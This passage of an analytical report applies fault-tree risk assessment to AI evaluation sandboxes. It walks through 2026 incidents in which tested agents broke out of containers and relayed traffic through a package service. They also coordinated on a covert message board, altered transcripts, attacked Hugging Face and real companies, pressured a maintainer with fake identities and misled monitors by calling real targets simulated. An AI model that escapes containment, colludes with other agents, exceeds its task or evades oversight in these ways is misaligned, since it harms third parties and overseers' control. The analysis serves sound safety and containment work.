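| Operation | Staff, credentials, procedures, updates | Could one person's mistake, one stolen password or one missed update weaken several layers? |
| Environment | Workload, power, network conditions, the agent itself | What could put several layers under strain at the same time? |

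The inventory already contains answers to some of these questions. For example, the Docker configuration file in AISI's Inspect affects both isolation and the network boundary, so it would appear in two branches of a tree, as S does.

Questions about operation should cover routine work as well as mistakes. Vesely and colleagues describe a system with a one-in-a-million chance of being down in a given month because of a hardware failure. Its operators also switch it off for five minutes each month for maintenance, which causes about a hundred times as much downtime as hardware failure. If an evaluator takes the monitor and the firewall offline for updates in the same five minutes, while agents are still running, two layers are missing at once although neither has failed.

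The environment of a power station includes heat, humidity, floods and earthquakes, while the most important part of a sandbox's environment may be the agent. The handbook defines a secondary failure as the failure of a component under conditions more severe than those it was qualified for, such as a tank bursting above its rated pressure. An agent much stronger than the layers were qualified for could cause secondary failures in several of them at once.

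Assumptions are the hardest coupling factor to find because they do not appear in a list of components. The false belief in the worked example, for instance, is not tied to any machine or maintainer. An assessor can look for such beliefs by asking the people responsible for each layer what they assume about the others. If the network team expects monitoring to catch any stray traffic, and the monitoring team expects the network to have none, the assessor has found a candidate for S.

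An analyst can also group too many components together. Recent guidance for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "common-cause component group" from NUREG/CR-5485. The components in such a group have a high potential to fail together and usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The guidance notes that uncertainty in the modelling can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate that potential and so distort decisions. An analyst of a sandbox could also group too few components, because the layers differ in kind and grouping only similar ones could miss what they share.

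### Fault trees and frontier AI

The idea of a fault tree with AI containment in it is at least a decade old. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a much larger top event, in which an AI far more intelligent than humans causes a global catastrophe. The third level of their tree has six conditions, all of which must hold:

- such an AI is possible through repeated self-improvement;
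- humans build the AI that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of them were highly uncertain. They argued that the tree could still help people see where the main uncertainties lay, which early events to watch for and which interventions might reduce the risk.

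Their caution about numbers was sensible, because a reader who sees six conditions under AND-gates may simply multiply their probabilities. If each condition had a 50% chance and all were independent, the catastrophe would have a probability of about 1.6%, compared with 50% if a single cause determined all six. The conditions plausibly share some causes, because developers who were overconfident about their design might neglect both containment and the AI's goals. The tree alone does not show to what extent the conditions share causes, and its shape could lead a reader to assume they are independent.

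Later researchers have put numbers on some AI risks, mostly with models other than fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. In one approach, researchers break a scenario, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step and use simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to an estimate of the annual damage. Another approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends explicitly on the events that influence it. It can represent partial dependence more naturally than a simple fault tree, but it needs many more estimates, and experts may have little basis for them. The workshop participants reached no consensus on which structure suits which risk.

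The same review found that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. One reason is that an AI model's abilities tend to improve together. Another is the work of considering every pair of parameters, since five parameters make ten pairs and ten make 45. A sandbox with six kinds of layer has only 15 pairs, so an assessor could examine each one by hand before deciding which shared causes to add to the tree.

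*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) draws on the engineering tradition that includes fault trees. It traces causal chains in both directions, forward from an AI system's capabilities and backward from harms to society. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the method produces bands of risk with documented assumptions rather than trying to derive exact probabilities from past failures. None of these works models the layers of a particular test sandbox. That problem is narrower and in some ways easier, because the evaluator built the sandbox and can inspect it.

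### Failures that nobody thought of

The main objection to a fault tree is that it contains only the failures its author thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI, and that reasoning with probabilities loses much of its meaning when the range of outcomes is indeterminate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that general-purpose systems with non-linear interactions can strain methods first developed for bounded, deterministic ones. In a sandbox, the agent may also be searching for the routes that the analyst missed.

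Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers most credible. They give the example of an engineer who duplicates a part that fails once in 1,000 times and calculates that both copies will fail together once in a million. If the engineer has ignored outside events with a probability of one in 10,000, the system is about a hundred times less reliable than calculated. They dismiss failure probabilities such as 10⁻¹⁶ as absurd, because such a system will fail much more often "in a way not considered".

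The objection rules out using a fault tree to prove that a sandbox is safe, but it has less force against using one to find out that a sandbox is unsafe. In a tree made only of AND-gates and OR-gates, adding a missing cut set can raise the probability of the top event but never lower it. If the estimates for the listed events are about right, an incomplete tree gives a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues similarly think that many AI risk models work as lower bounds, which are useful for comparing interventions but poorly suited to assuring safety. An evaluator could therefore reject a sandbox because its tree gives 0.0035 when the limit is 0.001, but could not approve it merely because the tree gives 0.0005.

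An early NASA calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing further quantitative risk analysis. NASA relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The estimate may have been too pessimistic if it used failure rates that were too high, but including any missing failure modes would have lowered it further.

The top of the tree can cover every case, because an agent that acts on an outside system has either broken a boundary that was in force or used a path that was not blocked. Lower levels can still have gaps, for example in the list of ways to break a boundary. An analyst can find some of them by taking each component in the inventory and asking what would happen if it failed, or if it worked as intended for the wrong user. If a component could plausibly help the agent but appears nowhere in the tree,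 a branch is probably missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also reports a recommendation to use published risk taxonomies to reduce blind spots.

The handbook marks the remaining gaps with a diamond, its symbol for an event that the analyst leaves undeveloped because it has too little effect or because information is lacking. In the worked example, a diamond could stand for "a way out that nobody has listed". With an invented probability of 0.02, and monitoring that misses one case in ten, it would add 0.002 and bring the total to about 0.0055. If the unlisted route also avoided the monitor, it would add the full 0.02, far more than all the other contributions combined. Nobody can measure this probability directly, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero, and including it forces the evaluator to defend a value.

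The choice of value would change the ranking. With the smaller addition, the false belief that the environment is sealed would account for 36% of the total instead of 57%. But correcting that belief would still reduce the probability of the top event by about 0.002, no matter how many other routes the analyst had missed.

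## OpenAI's July 2026 incident, layer by layer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is the best-documented containment failure so far. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the environment, the sequence of events and its own response. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

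### From the first notes to the restart

The trouble began during training, which took place in the same research environment as the evaluations. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to make the package service fetch them, and in the process left a file on the service. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file wrote a note there asking for it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, and the service had become what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents' shared credential allowed them to write to the service, so none of this required a software flaw.

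On 26 May agents used information partly drawn from the message board to exploit a flaw in the package service and make it send internet requests for them. Around that time an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July were unaware of the board.

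On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

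Heavy use by the agents brought the package service down late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders discovered that agents had administrator control. They took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt service came online on 6 July without the old messages. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

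### From the restart to detection

The earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are UTC). At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached a public website through the package service. By that evening agents were exchanging messages there again, without needing the credential that OpenAI had removed.

On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent used a flaw in the package service instead.

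On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used stolen credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 production servers, gain full control of at least one underlying machine and download four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected.

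OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about the package service at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine that hosted the package service. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July.

### Which layers held

| Layer | What it was for | What happened | What it shared |
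|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Keeping an agent's code off the machine underneath | Two agents broke out on 9 July | Access to the package service, with every other container that used it |
| Virtual machine | Confining an agent that left its container | OpenAI reports no break-out; agents went around it | Same access to the package service |
| Network boundary | Preventing uncontrolled connections to the internet | Blocked a direct connection but not traffic through the package service | Package service |
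| Credentials | Limiting agents to fetching packages | Agents gained administrator access on 26 June and 13 July | One credential for many workloads, until early July |
| Separation between runs | Keeping agents from communicating | Failed in May, and again on 8 July | Package service |
| Instructions | Restricting agents to the flaw named in the task | Agents looked for other ways to pass | One model behind about 95% of the agents involved |
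| Monitoring | Raising an alarm | Alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July; none reported during the Hugging Face intrusion | A store of secrets, with other systems |
| Human response | Stopping dangerous runs | Let the evaluation continue on 27 June; took over five hours on 19 July | Information that had not reached everyone who needed it |

The container and the virtual machine did little to keep agents off the internet. Agents could use the package service from inside their containers, and one reached a public website the day before the first container escape that OpenAI reports. In the fault tree from the previous section, this is the combination of B and C, in which an allowed service relays traffic and monitoring misses it.

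The virtual machine also did not protect the package service. On 19 July, agents that already controlled the service used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel to break out of its container and onto the host, without escaping from their own virtual machine. The service had weaker isolation than the sandboxes that depended on it, even though an agent could reach it from any of them.

Instructions worked poorly, as the earlier sections would suggest. The ExploitGym prompt told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. At least one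 agent declined to join the attack, but occasional refusals are far from enough to contain hundreds of agents.

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The alarm had already sounded by the time agents reached the secrets, and OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring. But if agents had reached the secrets earlier, OpenAI could have lost control of access and the ability to notice that loss at the same time.

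### The package service as a common cause

The network boundary and the separation between runs had different purposes, but both depended on the package service and failed through it. Agents could write to this service, and it could fetch material from outside. The timing in July makes it fairly clear that these were common-cause failures. An agent reached the internet about 16 hours before the first confirmed post on the new message board, so messages exchanged there did not cause the network boundary to fail. Agents also did not need the internet to leave messages on an internal server, so each layer could have failed without the other.

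The shared cause was broader than any one software flaw. OpenAI describes at least four flaws in the service that agents used between May and July. The repairs of 5 and 6 July blocked the known route to administrator access and removed the shared credential. The failed attempts on 6 July showed only that some requests no longer worked. Agents could still reach the service, and they defeated both layers again within two days of the rebuild.

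Repairing the service also didn't change the model. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the activity while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. In a later review, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI thinks this made agents more likely to use the package service as a message board during the evaluation. Training and evaluation shared an environment, so a model that encountered a weakness during training could learn to look for it during evaluation.

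The web cache, OpenAI's other approved route to the internet, was also supposed to control agents' internet access but gave them more than intended. In May, agents in an unrelated training workload used it to publish material on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

Keirstead, a security expert interviewed by the technology news site The Stack, proposed that agents ask an outside operator for packages, which the operator would put in a read-only location. Agents then could not have left notes for one another on the package service or made it send requests for them. Legitimate work would have been slower, but the arrangement would have removed the shared dependency instead of fixing one flaw at a time. OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment.

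### Cascades and slow responses

Other losses were cascades. On 13 July agents used their internet access to regain administrator control of the package service. On 19 July agents used control of the service to reach its host, then the surrounding cluster and credentials for other systems.

Stopping a run didn't necessarily remove what it had gained, so a cascade could continue after the original runs had ended. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

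The loss of isolation also affected the records, because some agents found a way out of their containers and could then make a transcript show something other than the command they had run. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but an assessor would want to know which records stay trustworthy if an agent leaves its container.

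The human failures were of a different kind. Monitoring and response form one barrier, and each part caused it to fail at a different time. On 27 June, monitoring worked but the response failed. OpenAI reports no alarm between 8 and 18 July, so the failure then was in detection. On 19 July, both parts worked, but too slowly to protect the secrets.

These delays made the technical failures worse. By 5 July, the message board had existed for 54 days, and agents had found a way to reach the internet 40 days earlier. During that time, two layers were down at once, and nobody who understood what both failures meant could stop the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier sightings as missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response, and has since changed its monitoring and shutdown rules.

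### How shared messages linked the runs

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs from 7 July onwards and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of these agents used the main message board by 13 July. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents never joined the board, but the runs of those that did were no longer independent tests of the sandbox.

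An invented example shows how much sharing discoveries can matter. Suppose that getting out requires two discoveries, and each run has an independent 1 in 100 chance of making each one. A run working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making both, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated runs gets out is about 11%. If the runs share their discoveries, one run can make the first and another the second. The chance then rises to more than 99.99%, and all 1,200 runs can use the same way out.

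Agents shared discoveries in a similar way on 11 July. One found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, another reproduced it and posted the details, and hundreds then turned to the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined in. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore closer to a few discoveries spreading through a shared channel than to 700 independent failures of the sandbox.

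The board also let agents continue work from one run to another. The agent that started the board was running short of its budget when a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first passed on its notes, and the second sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents ran experiments that were likely to make their own tasks fail but could produce information for the rest. Limiting how long one agent can work offers less protection if another can continue from its notes.

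Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. They qualify this by noting that agents sometimes overwrote one another's work and, by 13 July, had not found the general method of fooling the scorer that many of them were looking for.

### The part played by unsolvable tasks

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

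Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, but only 198 have no correct answer, and some of those may still be solvable. Either the estimate is too high, or models had obtained at least about 70 answers in ways the designers did not intend.

The two tasks that started the exchange of notes in May also depended on files that the agents could not reach. In both periods, the package service was one of the few tools available to a stuck agent. Unsolvable tasks can thus act as a coupling factor in the workload, because they lead many agents to look for another route at the same time, and the sandbox limits them to the same few tools.

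The figures do not separate this effect from the effect of time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board if they did more reasoning, and agents with hard tasks tend to reason for longer. Some agents had budgets far larger than those available in OpenAI's products. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have reduced the number of agents looking for a way out, but it would not have fixed the package service.

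### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The two investigations emphasize different motives for the agents. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

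The disagreement is narrower than it looks from those numbers. Most of the 100 showed both interests, and Wijk and colleagues found the two hard to tell apart, since an agent might want earlier attempts in order to learn how the scorer had judged them. They also had no time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI says that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents working on the attack after they had the correct answer.

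Those beliefs were wrong. Agents had read in ExploitGym's published paper that a correct answer counted only if they had obtained it through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so an agent could have passed with an answer obtained by a shortcut. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

The difference affects how an evaluator might respond. If agents had wanted only solutions, keeping those off the internet would have removed much of the reason to go there. But it would have done little to deter an agent that already had an answer and wanted to know how OpenAI would mark it. In both cases the test gave agents a reason to look outside the sandbox, so an evaluator should not assume that only agents with hostile aims will try to get past the layers.

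### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's response. Most of what the public knows about which layers held therefore comes from OpenAI alone, while the figures for agents and messages come from outside researchers working with OpenAI's data.

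OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, unless they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could not query the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

Their data on the message board seem fairly complete. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them, and they estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and the fuller set changed their account substantially.

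Interpreting so much material was harder, and the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Jackson and Ford (2026) object more generally in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company that built the model also chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

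Even less information is available about the human decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. For an assessor, the biggest gap is why staff decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. If one responder misjudged the alarm, better training or a second opinion might be enough. But if everyone assumed that the sandbox would hold, that belief may also have weakened the sandbox's design, its monitoring and the response to its alarms.

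## Environments left open: the Irregular and AISI incidents

OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers to reach Hugging Face. In several other evaluations in 2026, models attacked real organisations over an internet connection that was already open. Most of these attacks happened in the test environments of Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for several leading developers. Irregular had left the connection open by mistake. AISI had a similar incident in late July, but it had opened the connection on purpose.

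### One evaluator and four developers

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally made internet access available in some of these tests. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the fictional company and did not notice that it matched a little-known real domain.

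Anthropic described three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. OpenAI (2026) disclosed one on 4 August. Meta followed on 5 August, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its own case on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

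| Developer and model | Date of test (2026) | Runs | What the model did outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 1 | Took control of a third party's machine |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 4 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
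| Anthropic: internal research model | April or later | 1 | Broke into one company's application |
| Google: Gemini | May | 3 | Entered the systems of three companies |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Not stated | Exploited a flaw in a website and changed its database |
| OpenAI: model not named | Not stated | Not stated | Exploited a website whose domain matched the fictional target's name |

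The four developers have separate models, staff and security teams, but all of them depended on how Irregular had configured its environments. Even a developer with an excellent sandbox of its own could have had this failure. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about the incident and questioned the adequacy of its sandboxing and containment, but the sandbox was Irregular's. An assessor who took an inventory at each developer would find the shared cause only by asking who else runs the developer's tests.

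Irregular says that several models targeted the matching domain and that the incident involved a few of Irregular's customers. Different developers' models therefore seem to have attacked the same real company. Claude Opus 4.7 also found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

The shared evaluator also made the problem quicker to fix. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. By the end of the month, Irregular had told all four developers (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The public found out much more slowly. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google did not confirm that it was affected until six weeks later, and before then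 an outside assessor could not have known that the fault had reached a fourth developer.

### What Anthropic found and what it missed

Anthropic discovered the problem because of an unrelated accident, the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began to check whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test. Among 141,006 runs, it found three incidents across six runs. In four of those six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

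By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed anything at the time either, although Anthropic later estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to act.

PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's database. The mistake that had opened Irregular's network could not disable this outside safeguard, because PyPI's checks did not depend on what anyone believed about the network.

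Anthropic's review, which used AI agents to search the transcripts quickly, missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained the January incident, which SecurityWeek also traces to an Irregular evaluation. In an alignment assessment of 9 September, Anthropic described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those more closely and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

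The total is therefore four incidents in seven runs, and the seventh run was not among the original 141,006. The known Irregular cases date from January to early July. For about half a year, nobody reported escapes from these environments, mainly because nobody was looking for them.

Anthropic said the incidents could have been prevented or made less likely if someone had checked every route to the internet before the evaluations began, or if either company had monitored the runs live or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had depended mostly on one protective layer, namely how the test environment was set up.

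Since April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The block on outbound traffic didn't cover tests on Irregular's machines, for example. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

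### Why "no internet access" was not a second layer

In all four Anthropic incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. OpenAI's models received the same assurance. A designer might count this statement as a layer, assuming that a model told it has no connection will not look for one.

The sentence in the prompt could only have helped if the network was open, and in that case it was false. Whoever wrote it relied on the same false belief that had led everyone to leave the network unchecked, namely that the environment was sealed. This belief is event S in the fault tree drawn earlier.

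The invented numbers from that tree show how much a designer could overestimate the sentence's effect. The chance that an agent acts outside the test was 0.0035 per evaluation, of which S contributed 0.002. A designer who assumes that the sentence stops nine agents out of ten, whatever else has gone wrong, would calculate that it cuts the risk to 0.00035. But if the sentence is useless whenever S occurs, it reduces only the other 0.0015, to 0.00015. The true risk is then 0.00215, about six times the designer's estimate.

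The sentence probably did some harm. Anthropic's prompts also described the environment as a simulation, so a model that came across a real company could explain it as part of the simulation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for actors in the exercise.

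In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had acted on false information. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. The false sentence may have started the mistake, but it does not explain why the model persisted in it for so long.

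It explains even less about the two Opus models. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Both seem to have been affected more by the lack of any limit in the prompts on where to search for the hidden information.

Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the transcripts with changes. At the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). When Anthropic inserted a note from the operator prohibiting access, the figure fell to zero. An explicit prohibition would therefore have been closer to a real second layer, because it applies whether the network is open or closed.

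But its effect may not last. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run of more than a thousand actions could have even less effect. The replays were short and used transcripts in which the attack was already under way, and AI graders classified many of the results, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

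A model stopping by itself does not reliably show that a layer works. Google says that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and does not consider the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic's internal research model also broke off its attack after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

The false belief could also have weakened monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning and actions after a run. It had not been used on these evaluations, but Anthropic ran it on the transcripts after the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated made them look permissible. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

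Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem. In the internal research model's case, the monitor noticed the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. But a monitor that depends on the model's account of events shares the model's mistakes. One wrong assumption about a network could have passed from the configuration to the prompt, then to the model and then to the monitor.

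### One issue or several?

Irregular and Anthropic describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue, which it says originated in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, and the fourth took place in another challenge in the same environment.

The models also reached the internet by different routes. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. Mythos 5 got out using credentials it found during the exercise. The internal research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online. The early Opus 4.6 had found the same route in January.

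The two accounts may partly be about different things. Irregular's post focuses on the scenario with the unlucky company name, which seems to account for OpenAI's incident and Opus 4.7's four runs. The name played no part in the attacks by Anthropic's other three models. It also cannot fully explain Google's case, because Gemini entered three companies' systems. In two of its runs, according to Xinhua, Gemini used login details it had found in public repositories.

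Anthropic's description is more useful for finding common causes. If the fault lay in one scenario, checking fictional names against real domains would have removed it. But a closed network would have prevented all the incidents, including those in which the name was irrelevant. The open network is therefore the broader cause, which raises the question of why nobody noticed for half a year.

Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has since said that the isolation controls were not configured for these tests, and mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Such a deadline is itself a coupling factor because it leaves less time to check the configuration,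 agree on the wording of the prompt and read the logs.

Irregular also says its monitoring missed the attacks because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Models are supposed to attack things in these exercises, so ordinary security tools flag their legitimate actions too. These problems make monitoring difficult, but they would not have affected a test of whether the network was closed. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described keeping models offline as a matter of "basic control measures".

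The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four Anthropic cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is right about the network, but the models' behaviour was a separate weakness that varied between models. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5. Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute rates because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

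### AISI's open network

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while its staff were comparing two simulated networks as tests of hacking ability. They ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

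In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had chosen to give the agents internet access, which a human attacker would have, and to turn off the developers' classifiers. This was not a common-cause failure, because a layer that the evaluator deliberately removes cannot fail. In a fault tree, an open network has a probability of one. With the earlier invented numbers, and no false belief about the network, the chance of an agent acting outside the test would rise from about one in 670 to one in ten, which is the chance that monitoring misses it.

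AISI's monitoring was slow to detect the harmful activity, which began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The virtual machines around the agents remained secure, and no agent tried to break out of them.

The open internet linked runs that the virtual machines kept apart, much as OpenAI's package service had done. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that it had left there. The internet also linked models from different developers. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

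AISI's decision was deliberate and Irregular's mistake was not, but both evaluators had based their idea of acceptable risk on weaker models. AISI says it had considered open internet access acceptable for earlier generations and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not seen a clear need to tell models with alignment training how to behave online. Anthropic similarly noted about the Irregular tests that an exercise with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

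A single outdated judgement can remove or weaken several layers at the design stage. If evaluators think a model will stay within its exercise, they have little reason to close the network, write explicit limits into the prompt or build a live monitor. They also have less reason to worry about switching off the filters. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but all of them become wrong together when the models improve. An assessor should therefore ask when evaluators last reviewed that judgement, and for which models.

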